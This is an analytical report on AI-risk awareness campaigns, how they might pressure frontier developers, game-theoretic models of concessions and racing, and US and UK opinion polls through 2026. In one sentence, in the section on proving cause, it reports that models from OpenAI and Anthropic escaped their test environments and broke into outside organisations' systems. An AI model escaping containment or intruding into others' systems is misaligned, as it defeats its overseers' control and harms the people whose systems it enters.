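# Public awareness campaigns about AI risk and their effect on developer and business priorities

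## AI risk campaigns and how they might influence companies

Since the mid-2010s, researchers, campaign groups and some people inside AI companies have warned the public about the dangers of advanced AI. Some warn mainly of extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. Others campaign on near-term harms, which AI already causes or people expect soon, such as job loss, fraud, bias, pollution and harm to children. Many campaigners hope that an informed public will make companies give safety a higher priority. They mainly want to influence frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models, but also businesses that use AI.

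Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by one of the main campaign groups, says that more than half of AI experts see a one in ten chance that the technology will cause human extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of an imminent danger to humanity. Both statements could be true, since a person can see a one in ten chance of eventual extinction without thinking it is imminent. Whether campaigners are right also doesn't determine whether they influence companies, which can act on a mistaken warning or ignore a correct one.

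### What counts as an awareness campaign

An awareness campaign is an organised effort to inform the public about a risk through open letters, advertising, videos, books, protests or press work. Lobbyists, by contrast, ask officials for a particular decision. The Economic Policy Institute's *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*, a letter to members of Congress about AI in the workplace, is lobbying in this sense. Product advertising is meant to persuade people to buy something. Companies make statements on their own behalf, usually with an interest in how they look.

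Public campaigns about AI risk can overlap with lobbying and with companies' own statements. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* describes a petition against a ten-year ban on state AI rules, in which organisers gathered ordinary people's names in order to lobby. Company leaders have also signed outside groups' warnings, and their signatures are both part of a campaign and a company's public statement about itself.

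### From the 2015 letter to Team Human

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on AI on 12 January 2015, after circulating it at a conference in Puerto Rico. More than 150 people signed at first, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk. They asked for research on how to make AI systems robust and beneficial. One signatory, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, said the purpose was to get AI researchers and developers to pay more attention to safety. The letter was also meant to inform the general public without alarming them.

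The institute's letter of March 2023 was far blunter. A week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. They also wanted independent audits and more regulation. Over 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no pause followed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on extinction risk, thought six months was far too little, while the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and others thought the letter focused on a science-fiction scenario instead of problems people already had. Reid Hoffman, a technology investor, dismissed it as virtue signalling.

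On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of people signed it, including more than 100 professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had proposed using a single sentence to draw a broader consensus than a long letter could. But the statement contains no demands on companies, so a chief executive could sign it without promising anything. Some journalists suspected that company leaders had signed it for public relations or to encourage rules that would favour established firms.

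PauseAI, founded in Utrecht by the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, held its first protest in the same month, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. By May 2024 its supporters were demonstrating in thirteen countries. They want to halt training of the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely. In 2026 the group also pressed for a treaty between the United States and China and for a bill called the AI Risk Evaluation Act, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account. The participant found the group's meetings with congressional staff encouraging but hard to evaluate.

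In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched the next large letter, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that would surpass human abilities) until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely, and strong public support. The institute lists 134,015 signatories. It says it checks published names through email verification, duplicate filters and staff review, which makes gross inflation unlikely but doesn't show how much signing meant to each person. The early signatories crossed party lines. They included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the American right, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates, and the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

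*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, widened the coalition again. About forty organisations endorsed it, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, child-safety groups and PauseAI. Its themes are human control, company accountability and the protection of children, work and family life. The institute hides the number of individual signatures. The online petition group Ekō has set a target of one million signatures for *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026). Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) combines complaints about surveillance and energy bills with the warning that AI should not "wipe us out".

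Paid advertising had begun a month earlier. Combs reports in *'Protect what's human'* that the institute spent $8 million on a campaign of the same name. In one of the one-minute films, a narrator asks whether children will grow up with real friends, teachers and first dates. Another praises the hands that built America and ends with a call to regulate AI. The films hardly mention extinction. Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai after her son's suicide, endorsed the campaign.

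Team Human, launched in autumn 2026, relies on online video creators. Its supporters sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and the Center for AI Safety promises to deliver their names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. *#TeamHuman* advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers combined. The science presenter Mark Rober has the most, with 83 million. The combined figure surely counts some people more than once, and it does not show how many have signed.

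### Who runs and pays for the campaigns

Three non-profits, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the British group ControlAI, appear repeatedly in campaigns about AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that for about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. Campaigns have only recently turned to mass audiences. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 projects through a digital media programme with a planned budget of $100,000 a month. ControlAI hires creators because they reach far more people than its own channel, whose videos together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

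Two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Industry-backed political groups accuse the movement of promoting rules that would favour the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety practices, worries instead that many safety advocates are too close to AI companies to propose anything that would hurt those companies.

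Other groups campaign on present harms. About 800 artists, writers and actors joined "Stealing Isn't Innovation", a campaign against AI companies' use of their work (Sato, 2026, *Hundreds of creatives warn against an AI slop future*, The Verge). Unions campaign on jobs, and researchers such as Gebru on bias and the concentration of power. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts six camps in American AI politics and finds that the AI ethics camp has influence but no election money. Merve Hickok, head of the non-profit Center for AI and Digital Policy, complains that funding on both sides of the extinction debate has polarised the field and drawn policymakers away from civil rights. Her organisation still endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, which suggests that campaigns on present harms and on extinction overlap to some extent.

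### The causal chain

For public awareness to alter what a company does, six things have to happen, more or less in order.

1. **Exposure.** People come across the message. View counts are the usual measure, and a crude one, since a view records that a video started and nothing about attention.
2. **Belief.** People come to think that the risk is real, or that companies should do more about it.
3. **Salience.** The issue is on their minds and weighs in their choices, which is different from having an opinion on it when a pollster asks.
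4. **Action.** They sign, protest, cancel a subscription, vote, sue or resign.
5. **Pressure on a company.** The action threatens something that managers care about, such as revenue, recruitment or freedom from regulation.
6. **Company decision.** Managers change something in response. They may also do the opposite and spend money on defeating the campaigners.

Far more American voters favour human control of AI than treat AI as their most important issue. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that in a poll conducted for its sponsors, 80% of American voters preferred a vision of AI that serves people under human control, while 10% preferred fast progress with few rules. The sponsors wrote both descriptions and combined several attractive things in their own, so the margin overstates support for their position. Even a fairer question of this kind would not measure how much the issue matters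 to voters. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in a New York Times/Siena poll shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, fewer than 0.5% of respondents named AI or data centres, unprompted, as the issue that mattered most to their vote.

Campaigns lose people at each step between seeing a message and acting on it, and these losses multiply. If half of the people who see a message believe it, half of those come to care about it, and half of those act, then only one viewer in eight acts. In practice the shares are probably much smaller. Campaigners know about this problem. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations, includes finding messages that move people "from concern to action" in its list of tasks.

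Most of the current campaigners expect public concern to influence companies through government. Team Human's organisers write that "governments won't act without seeing how much the public cares". Ekō plans to give its million names to lawmakers and regulators, but also to technology executives. The 2015 letter hardly needed the public because it was addressed to the developers themselves.

### Five routes to a company

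Campaigns can influence AI companies through their customers, who can leave or ask for safer products before they buy. This requires either many individuals or a few large business buyers. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has a project to create demand for better AI systems, but this kind of work is a small part of what campaigners do.

**Staff** are fewer and harder to replace. In 2024, PauseAI protesters in San Francisco appealed to them directly with signs urging people to quit OpenAI. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, signed a statement on slowing development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In it, they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

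Investors can withhold money or demand more information about the risks. Campaigns may gain more influence through investors as AI companies sell shares to the public, which Anthropic filed to do in October 2026.

A lawsuit needs only one determined plaintiff, so a campaign can influence companies through the courts without changing mass opinion. Garcia and the companies settled out of court. She had also testified before Congress before she joined the advertising campaign.

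Lawmakers can bind all competing developers at once. This matters because, as both Team Human's organisers and many company employees argue, a developer that slows down alone may lose ground to the others.

Pressure through customers, staff and investors is private politics, the attempt to change a company without going through government. Pressure through one route can also strengthen pressure through another, as when a congressman backed the employees' statement within a week of its publication.

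### Four signs of a changed priority

Outsiders cannot see how much a company's managers care about safety, but they can observe four kinds of evidence, listed here from the least to the most demanding for the company.

- **Public words:** speeches, interviews, signatures on letters. They cost little and managers can take them back.
- **Written rules:** usage policies, voluntary commitments, and safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Six American companies signed one set of voluntary commitments at the White House in September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Outsiders can hold a company to its rules, but the company can also rewrite them. PauseAI protested at OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024 partly because OpenAI had changed its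 policy against military use.
- **Budget and staff:** the money, people and computing power that go to safety work. These are hard to see from outside.
- **Product changes or pace of development:** withdrawing a feature, delaying a release, pausing the training of a model.

A change counts as a sacrifice if the company gives up money, time, staff, computing power or market position. Most changes in the last two groups count, but most in the first two do not unless a rule stops the company from doing something profitable.

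Campaigners disagree about how to judge a developer's pace. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute between those who want to persuade developers to stop advancing AI and those who want the developers they consider most responsible to stay in the lead. An advocate of the second strategy might see a faster Anthropic as a success, while a PauseAI member would see it as a failure.

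### Why cause is hard to prove

If a developer delayed a model in October 2026, just after Team Human's launch, the campaign might be one cause, but other events that year could also have contributed. New models had made AI safety far more visible in Washington by May, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into outside organisations' systems. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*, attention surged after the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on 9 September that he had left Anthropic over extinction risk, and company chiefs then added to it by calling for a slowdown. Even one politician's statement can have several causes, as when Congressman Gottheimer (2026) cited both the escapes and the employees' warnings in *STATEMENT*, his endorsement of the employees' letter.

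There is no comparison group for measuring the campaigns' effect on companies. Frontier developers are few and all follow the same news, so nobody can compare a company that faced the campaigns with a similar one that did not. Developers can also influence the campaigns. The March 2023 letter appeared when GPT-4 had already made AI a leading story, and some of the best-known warnings come from inside the companies whose behaviour they might explain. Both sides also have reasons to misjudge the effect. After the midterms, the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy published an article in *Statement* headlined "The pro-human movement is winning" (Kleinman, 2026). Industry-backed groups had already accused safety groups of claiming credit for other people's victories.

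Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different links.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | View counts, advertising reach, surveys of what people have heard | Whether anyone paid attention |
| Belief | Experiments that show a message to a random half of participants; repeated surveys | Whether the effect lasts outside the experiment |
| Salience | Polls that let people name their own top issue; studies of news coverage | Whether people do anything about it |
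| Action | Signatures, cancellations, turnout at protests, votes, lawsuits | What the same people would have done anyway |
| Pressure on a company | Lost sales, resignations, legal costs, new laws, published safety ratings | Whether managers noticed or cared |
| Company decision | Company filings, spending, internal documents, staff accounts | Which of several pressures decided the matter |

Experiments provide the strongest evidence, but only about the early links in the causal chain, where researchers can randomly assign what people see. Studies of earlier industries help with the later links because activists targeted some firms and not others, which lets researchers compare them, though clothing brands and chemical plants are only a rough guide to AI developers. For AI companies themselves, the main method is process tracing, which tests a causal claim in a single case by checking the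 timing, the reasons people gave and the rival explanations. A researcher tracing the hypothetical delay of October 2026 would check when managers first discussed it, whether anyone mentioned public opinion, and whether the model had simply failed a test.

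## When public pressure should change a company's choices

A campaign can pressure a company only while enough people are paying attention. Two theories from 1972 explain how news coverage directs public attention and why that attention rarely stays on one problem for long.

### News coverage and public attention

Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people consider important. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, looked for this effect in the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which problems the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and compared the answers with coverage in the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. The issues covered most prominently were almost exactly the ones voters named most often,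 with a correlation of 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match. Even among voters who leaned towards one candidate, the answers usually matched the news as a whole more closely than the news about their own side.

The political scientist Bernard Cohen had already written that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

A correlation across a handful of issues in one town is weak evidence of cause, as McCombs and Shaw accepted. Journalists and voters might have been reacting to the same events, though McCombs and Shaw thought this unlikely because most voters saw the campaign only through the news. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) later provided firmer evidence from a randomised experiment with news articles. Over a week, the articles raised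 online discussion of a policy area by about 63% of a normal day's volume.

If agenda-setting theory is right, news coverage should raise the salience of AI more easily than it changes opinions about it. That would help campaigners, because AI still has low salience among voters. But coverage can make AI salient without making extinction risk salient. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how agenda-setting research widened to include the aspects of an issue that the news emphasises, bringing it close to the study of framing. A month of stories about data centres and electricity bills could make AI a bigger issue while leaving most people no more concerned about extinction.

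Public attention also fades. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. In the second stage, dramatic events alarm the public, and people feel confident that the country can solve the problem quickly. In the third, they realise how much a solution would cost and that many people benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue is usually attracting attention. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional notice, but the agencies and programmes that the government created at the peak mostly survive.

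Downs expected this cycle for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many or powerful people, and are not exciting in themselves. Some near-term harms from AI fit this description well. A chatbot may seriously harm a small number of children while millions of people enjoy using it. Extinction risk fits less well because it threatens everyone. But nobody suffers from it yet, so campaigners depend on new events to keep people interested. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), writes that journalists move on to fresher stories unless such events occur. He adds that they find it hard to build a compelling story around consensus, which could hurt AI campaigns that recruit supporters from both parties.

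Downs relied on his impressions of American politics. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea with 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or abolition of an agency. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Where the comparison was possible, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. A new agency may achieve little, but the result suggests that campaigners should use a peak of attention to win something that outlasts it, such as a law or a regulator.

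### The concession condition

Whether a company gives way while attention lasts is a question about its costs. Baron (2001), in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, developed an early theory of private politics, in which activists have influence over a firm because the public might support their cause. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, modelled a single campaign. An activist group makes a demand, promises a reward if the company agrees and threatens harm if it refuses. The harm might be a boycott, bad publicity, difficulty in recruiting graduates or unwelcome interest from politicians. The company gives way only if

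profit after conceding + reward ≥ profit from current practices − harm.

Baron and Diermeier compare this to extortion, because the company ends up worse off whether it agrees or refuses. They expect threats to be more common than rewards, partly because an activist's praise rarely brings in much business. Without the reward, and with some doubt about whether the harm will happen, the condition becomes approximately

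p × L > C

where *p* is the chance that pressure causes the company a loss, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the cost of giving way. The loss must also be one that the company can avoid by conceding. If a second group would attack it anyway, a concession to the first is worth less. A company also has little reason to improve its practices in advance if activists will respond by simply demanding more.

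An awareness campaign mostly raises *p*. Courts and lawmakers can raise *L* by increasing damages or fines. Campaigners also have some control over *C*, because it depends on what they ask for.

A hypothetical company sells a chatbot to the public and also trains frontier models. Campaigners demand that it add a child-safety setting that limits what the chatbot will discuss with minors, and that it stop training new models for six months. The figures below are invented, and *p* is the chance of a loss over the next year.

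| | Child-safety setting | Six-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of giving way (*C*) | $50 million | $6 billion |
| Loss if the pressure works (*L*) | $1.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Chance of that loss (*p*) | 10% | 10% |
| Expected loss (*p × L*) | $150 million | $500 million |
| Cheaper choice for the company | Agree | Refuse |

The setting costs $20 million to build and $30 million a year in lost use. The company agrees to it because refusing could lead to lawsuits and the loss of schools and families as customers. It should agree whenever *p* is above about 3%. The halt would leave expensive computers idle and give rivals six months to win customers. The expected loss from refusing the halt is more than three times the expected loss from refusing the setting, but only a twelfth of what the halt would cost. Refusing the halt would be cheaper than accepting it even if the $5 billion loss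 were certain.

A smaller demand could succeed with the same pressure. If the cost of a halt is proportional to its length, two weeks would cost about $460 million, slightly less than the expected loss. In Baron and Diermeier's model, activists raise their demand only until the company is indifferent between agreeing and refusing, so they would never ask this company for six months. Real campaigners might still do so for good reasons, such as also trying to persuade a government.

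The company's decision can change as attention fades. Suppose *p* has fallen to 1% a year later. The expected loss from dropping the child-safety setting is now $15 million, but keeping it still costs $30 million a year in lost use. A company that cares only about money would switch it off, unless a law or contract prevented it. A company that expects attention to fade may also refuse to adopt the setting at first and wait for the pressure to pass.

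The company can also fight back, for instance with its own publicity. Baron and Diermeier find that if a campaign is more likely to fail than to succeed, extra public support makes the company fight harder, because the threat has become more serious but is still worth resisting. More support weakens the company's resistance only when the campaign will probably succeed.

### The race between two developers

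The cost of conceding also depends on what competitors do. A company that concedes alone has higher costs than its rivals, so it wants them to concede too. The Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, campaigned against Citigroup for financing damaging projects in developing countries. According to Baron and Diermeier, after Citigroup conceded, its chief executive offered to call the group's next two targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to make similar changes.

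This problem could be much worse for frontier developers. Suppose there are only two, A and B, and each can either slow down or continue at full speed. The invented payoffs below show how much each outcome is worth to each company. Both companies do better if they both slow down than if they both race, because they spend less and face a smaller risk of a ruinous disaster.

| | B slows down | B continues |
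|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 10 |
| **A continues** | A gets 10, B gets 1 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B slows down, A gets 10 by continuing and 8 by slowing down. If B continues, A gets 5 by continuing and 1 by slowing down. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both continue and get 5 each, although both would prefer to slow down together and get 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

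Now suppose that campaigners target A alone and can make it lose 3 units if it continues. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by slowing down, so it continues. If the campaigners can make A lose 5 units instead, it slows down. But B then moves ahead at full speed and gets 10, so the campaigners have won a major concession from A without slowing B.

Pressure on both companies works better. With a loss of 3 units for each company that continues, A prefers to slow down if it expects B to do the same, because slowing down now gives it 8 units and continuing gives it 7. If it expects B to continue, it continues too, so the result depends on whether the companies trust each other to slow down. With a loss of 5 units, each slows down whatever it expects the other to do. A binding rule has the same effect if the penalty is greater than 4 units, the most that either company can gain by breaking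 it. Both companies would do better under such a rule than in the original race, so a company might reasonably resist a campaign against itself and welcome a law that also covered its rival.

In a conditional pledge, each company promises to slow down only if the other does. This avoids the worst outcome, in which a company slows down alone. If both sign and keep their word, they get 8 each. If one refuses to sign, both continue and get 5 each, as they would have without the pledge. But a company can cheat by signing and secretly continuing. It then gets 10 until its rival finds out, and the public can't punish it for a broken promise that nobody has noticed.

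Researchers disagree about whether real AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents a similar table for the view that an actor should race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. It rejects that view, arguing that racing raises the risks, probably brings smaller benefits than its supporters expect and makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models competition between two states, cites an argument that the race is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it can rely on the other to show restraint too.

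Whether competing firms race or slow down may depend on the size of the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they slow to the speed of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. At intermediate levels, either outcome is stable.

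The danger must be considerable before firms that care only about profit would even want a joint slowdown. If both start level with safety research, pacing together pays at least as well as racing together when

effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*) × (α − β).

The effective hazard is roughly the yearly risk of disaster from racing, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. As an invented example, if racing raised profits by 20% a year and safety research moved at half of top speed, the hazard would have to reach 10% a year. Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint is easier to sustain if firms also care about the harm to society. Awareness campaigns might therefore help by convincing managers that the risk is higher than they thought. At intermediate risk, campaigns might also lead each firm to expect restraint from the other.

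In the same model, secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide new capabilities for some time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A demand that developers disclose what their internal models can do burdens them far less than a demand to halt, and disclosure could make a later slowdown easier to agree on.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides limited evidence that people in a race react strongly to their rivals. The researchers analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half. Unsafe development also gave a larger immediate reward, but it increased the player's own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to how often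 players chose it, contrary to the prediction the researchers had registered before collecting the data. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to develop unsafely after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also encouraged it. The players had no companies to protect and no public to answer to, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about campaigns. But it gives a reason to doubt that a larger penalty on each company separately would be enough.

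### When a reputation for safety pays

Some safety measures earn or save a company money. *The Economics and Politics of Corporate Social Performance* lists consumers, investors and employees among the people who can reward a firm for good conduct. A bank may choose an AI supplier because its models are less likely to leak data, and a researcher may accept lower pay to work at a company that takes safety seriously. Such gains reduce *C*. If they exceed the other costs of a change, the company should make the change without any threat. An awareness campaign can help by teaching customers to ask for it.

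The same gains could affect the race. Suppose that being the only careful developer is worth 5 extra units. If B continues, A now gets 6 by slowing down and only 5 by continuing, so it slows down. B still continues because it gets 10 by doing so and only 8 by joining A. Joining A would not earn B the extra 5 units, since neither company would stand out as careful if both slowed down. A reputation for safety can therefore support better practices at one company without slowing the leading developer.

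The market probably rewards some kinds of safety more than others. Business customers benefit directly from a reliable product, but few would gain anything from a six-month delay to the next model, even if the delay reduced the risk for everyone.

### Predictions to test

If the simple model is right, developers under similar pressure should meet inexpensive demands before expensive ones. They should add parental controls and publish safety policies before they delay products, and delay products before they halt training. If a developer gave up billions of dollars because of a campaign, with no law, technical problem or agreement with rivals to explain it, that would be strong evidence against the model. Inexpensive concessions are harder to interpret because the company might have been planning them anyway.

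Consumer brands should give in to public pressure sooner than companies that sell to other businesses, because people can more easily harm a brand they buy from. Baron and Diermeier cite an earlier study of the animal rights group PETA, whose campaigns against animal testing succeeded with cosmetics firms but failed with pharmaceutical companies. By this reasoning, a developer with a popular chatbot is easier to influence than one that mainly supplies models to other companies.

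Campaigners can sometimes get round this by targeting a company's customers. The Rainforest Action Network won promises from the retailers Kinko's, Home Depot and Lowe's to stop selling products made from old-growth timber. The timber company Boise Cascade, which stood to lose part of its market, then agreed to stop logging old-growth forests. According to *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016), campaigns of this kind exposed many more firms to activist pressure. The Rainforest Action Network avoids the word "boycott" because it finds lost sales too hard to demonstrate, a problem also found in statistical studies of boycotts.

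Public pressure probably affects companies less as public attention fades. Companies are likely to make most of their concessions during or soon after peaks in news coverage, and later to weaken those that cost money every year, unless a law or contract protects them. Timing alone is poor evidence that pressure caused a concession, though, since a serious accident can cause both the coverage and the concession.

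The race also implies that companies facing costly demands should prefer rules that bind their rivals too over promises that bind only themselves. In September 2026, several company leaders supported a slowdown across the industry, which fits this prediction, but they might equally have done so because they believed a slowdown was right.

Firms that campaigners never target may change their practices to avoid becoming the next target, which could make all these predictions harder to test. In Baron and Diermeier's model, two identical firms competing to avoid a campaign can change more than the activist would have demanded from either. Researchers who compare targeted firms with untargeted ones would then underestimate the campaign's effect.

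### Leaders who act on conviction

Company leaders do not always choose the cheapest option. Some founded or joined AI companies because they were worried about the technology, and others believe that slowing down would deprive people of medical and economic benefits. Baron distinguishes between changes that firms make for profit, out of altruism, and under threat. Baron and Diermeier also allow for companies that refuse on principle to give in to coercion.

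The concession condition can include such convictions through one more term:

p × L + V > C

Here *V* is the amount of company money that leaders would give up to make a change they believe in, and it is negative if they think the change is wrong. In the invented example, leaders would accept the six-month halt only if *V* were more than $5.5 billion, and investors might replace them before they spent that much. Leaders who would give up more than $100 million to avoid the child-safety setting would refuse it despite the pressure.

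Campaigns can threaten companies with losses, but they can also change convictions, as the organisers of the 2015 open letter hoped to do. Greater concern about AI does not always make leaders want to slow down, however. A chief executive who thinks that rivals are reckless may conclude that the safest course is to stay ahead of them. For this person, slowing down alone has moral as well as financial drawbacks, and a campaign about the dangers of AI could strengthen their resolve to continue.

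Adding *V* also creates a risk of circular reasoning, since a large enough value could explain any decision after the fact. Researchers need evidence of leaders' convictions that is independent of the decision they are trying to explain. If a company paid for costly safety work years before the public took an interest, conviction is the more likely reason. If its leaders resisted a change for years and then made it a week before a court hearing, pressure probably caused the change.

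## What opinion surveys show about public concern

An awareness campaign threatens a company only if a fair number of people share the campaigners' concerns, and a large majority of Americans do. Most think AI is developing too fast, distrust the people who run AI companies, and are at least somewhat worried about human survival. But very few of them base their vote on the issue, and many who are worried use AI every day.

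### Levels of concern in autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported on 30 September that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. A similar share, 74%, had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Most respondents (86%) supported independent safety standards for developers, even if the standards slowed development. When asked to choose, 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

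Other September polls had similar results. CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% would stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% would slow it down. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. That figure apparently comes from the Politico poll on extinction that Talking Points Memo discussed at the time.

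*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC from 24 to 28 September. Of those surveyed, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half did about promoting innovation.

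Figures on extinction depend heavily on the question. In The Argument's *NEW POLL* (2026), a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That is far below Quinnipiac's 73%, but a person can reasonably be concerned about a 2% chance of extinction without calling it likely. Answers about likelihood also need some caution, because some people evidently agree that almost any disaster is possible when a pollster suggests it. In an early YouGov survey of nine possible causes of extinction, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 25% for an alien invasion.

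People tend to mention other dangers of AI before extinction. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why, and their most common reason was that AI would erode human abilities. Quinnipiac found in September that 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) shows that in June and July, 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy over the next ten years, 61% expected harm to children's safety online and 58% expected harm to jobs. But earlier in the year, 57% had told the same pollsters that they expected AI to benefit medical research.

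YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry grew after a week of warnings in September. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* finds that privacy and trust are the main concerns and that half the population still uses AI every week.

### Trends since 2021

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on public opinion about AI are rare and that most surveys only provide a snapshot. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has one of the better series. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. For the latest round, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, before the September warnings.

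| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Aged 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

The only big jump in concern among all adults came between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the pause letter and the extinction statement followed in the spring of 2023. The letters may have contributed, but millions of people were also trying a capable chatbot for the first time. Since then the overall figure has hardly moved, although campaigners have spent much more on reaching the public.

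Young adults are the exception, with a rise of 16 points in two years. Worry about jobs is a likely reason. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. By this measure, concern was about the same in 2026 as in 2023, though a comparison with 2025 alone would suggest a sharp turn against AI.

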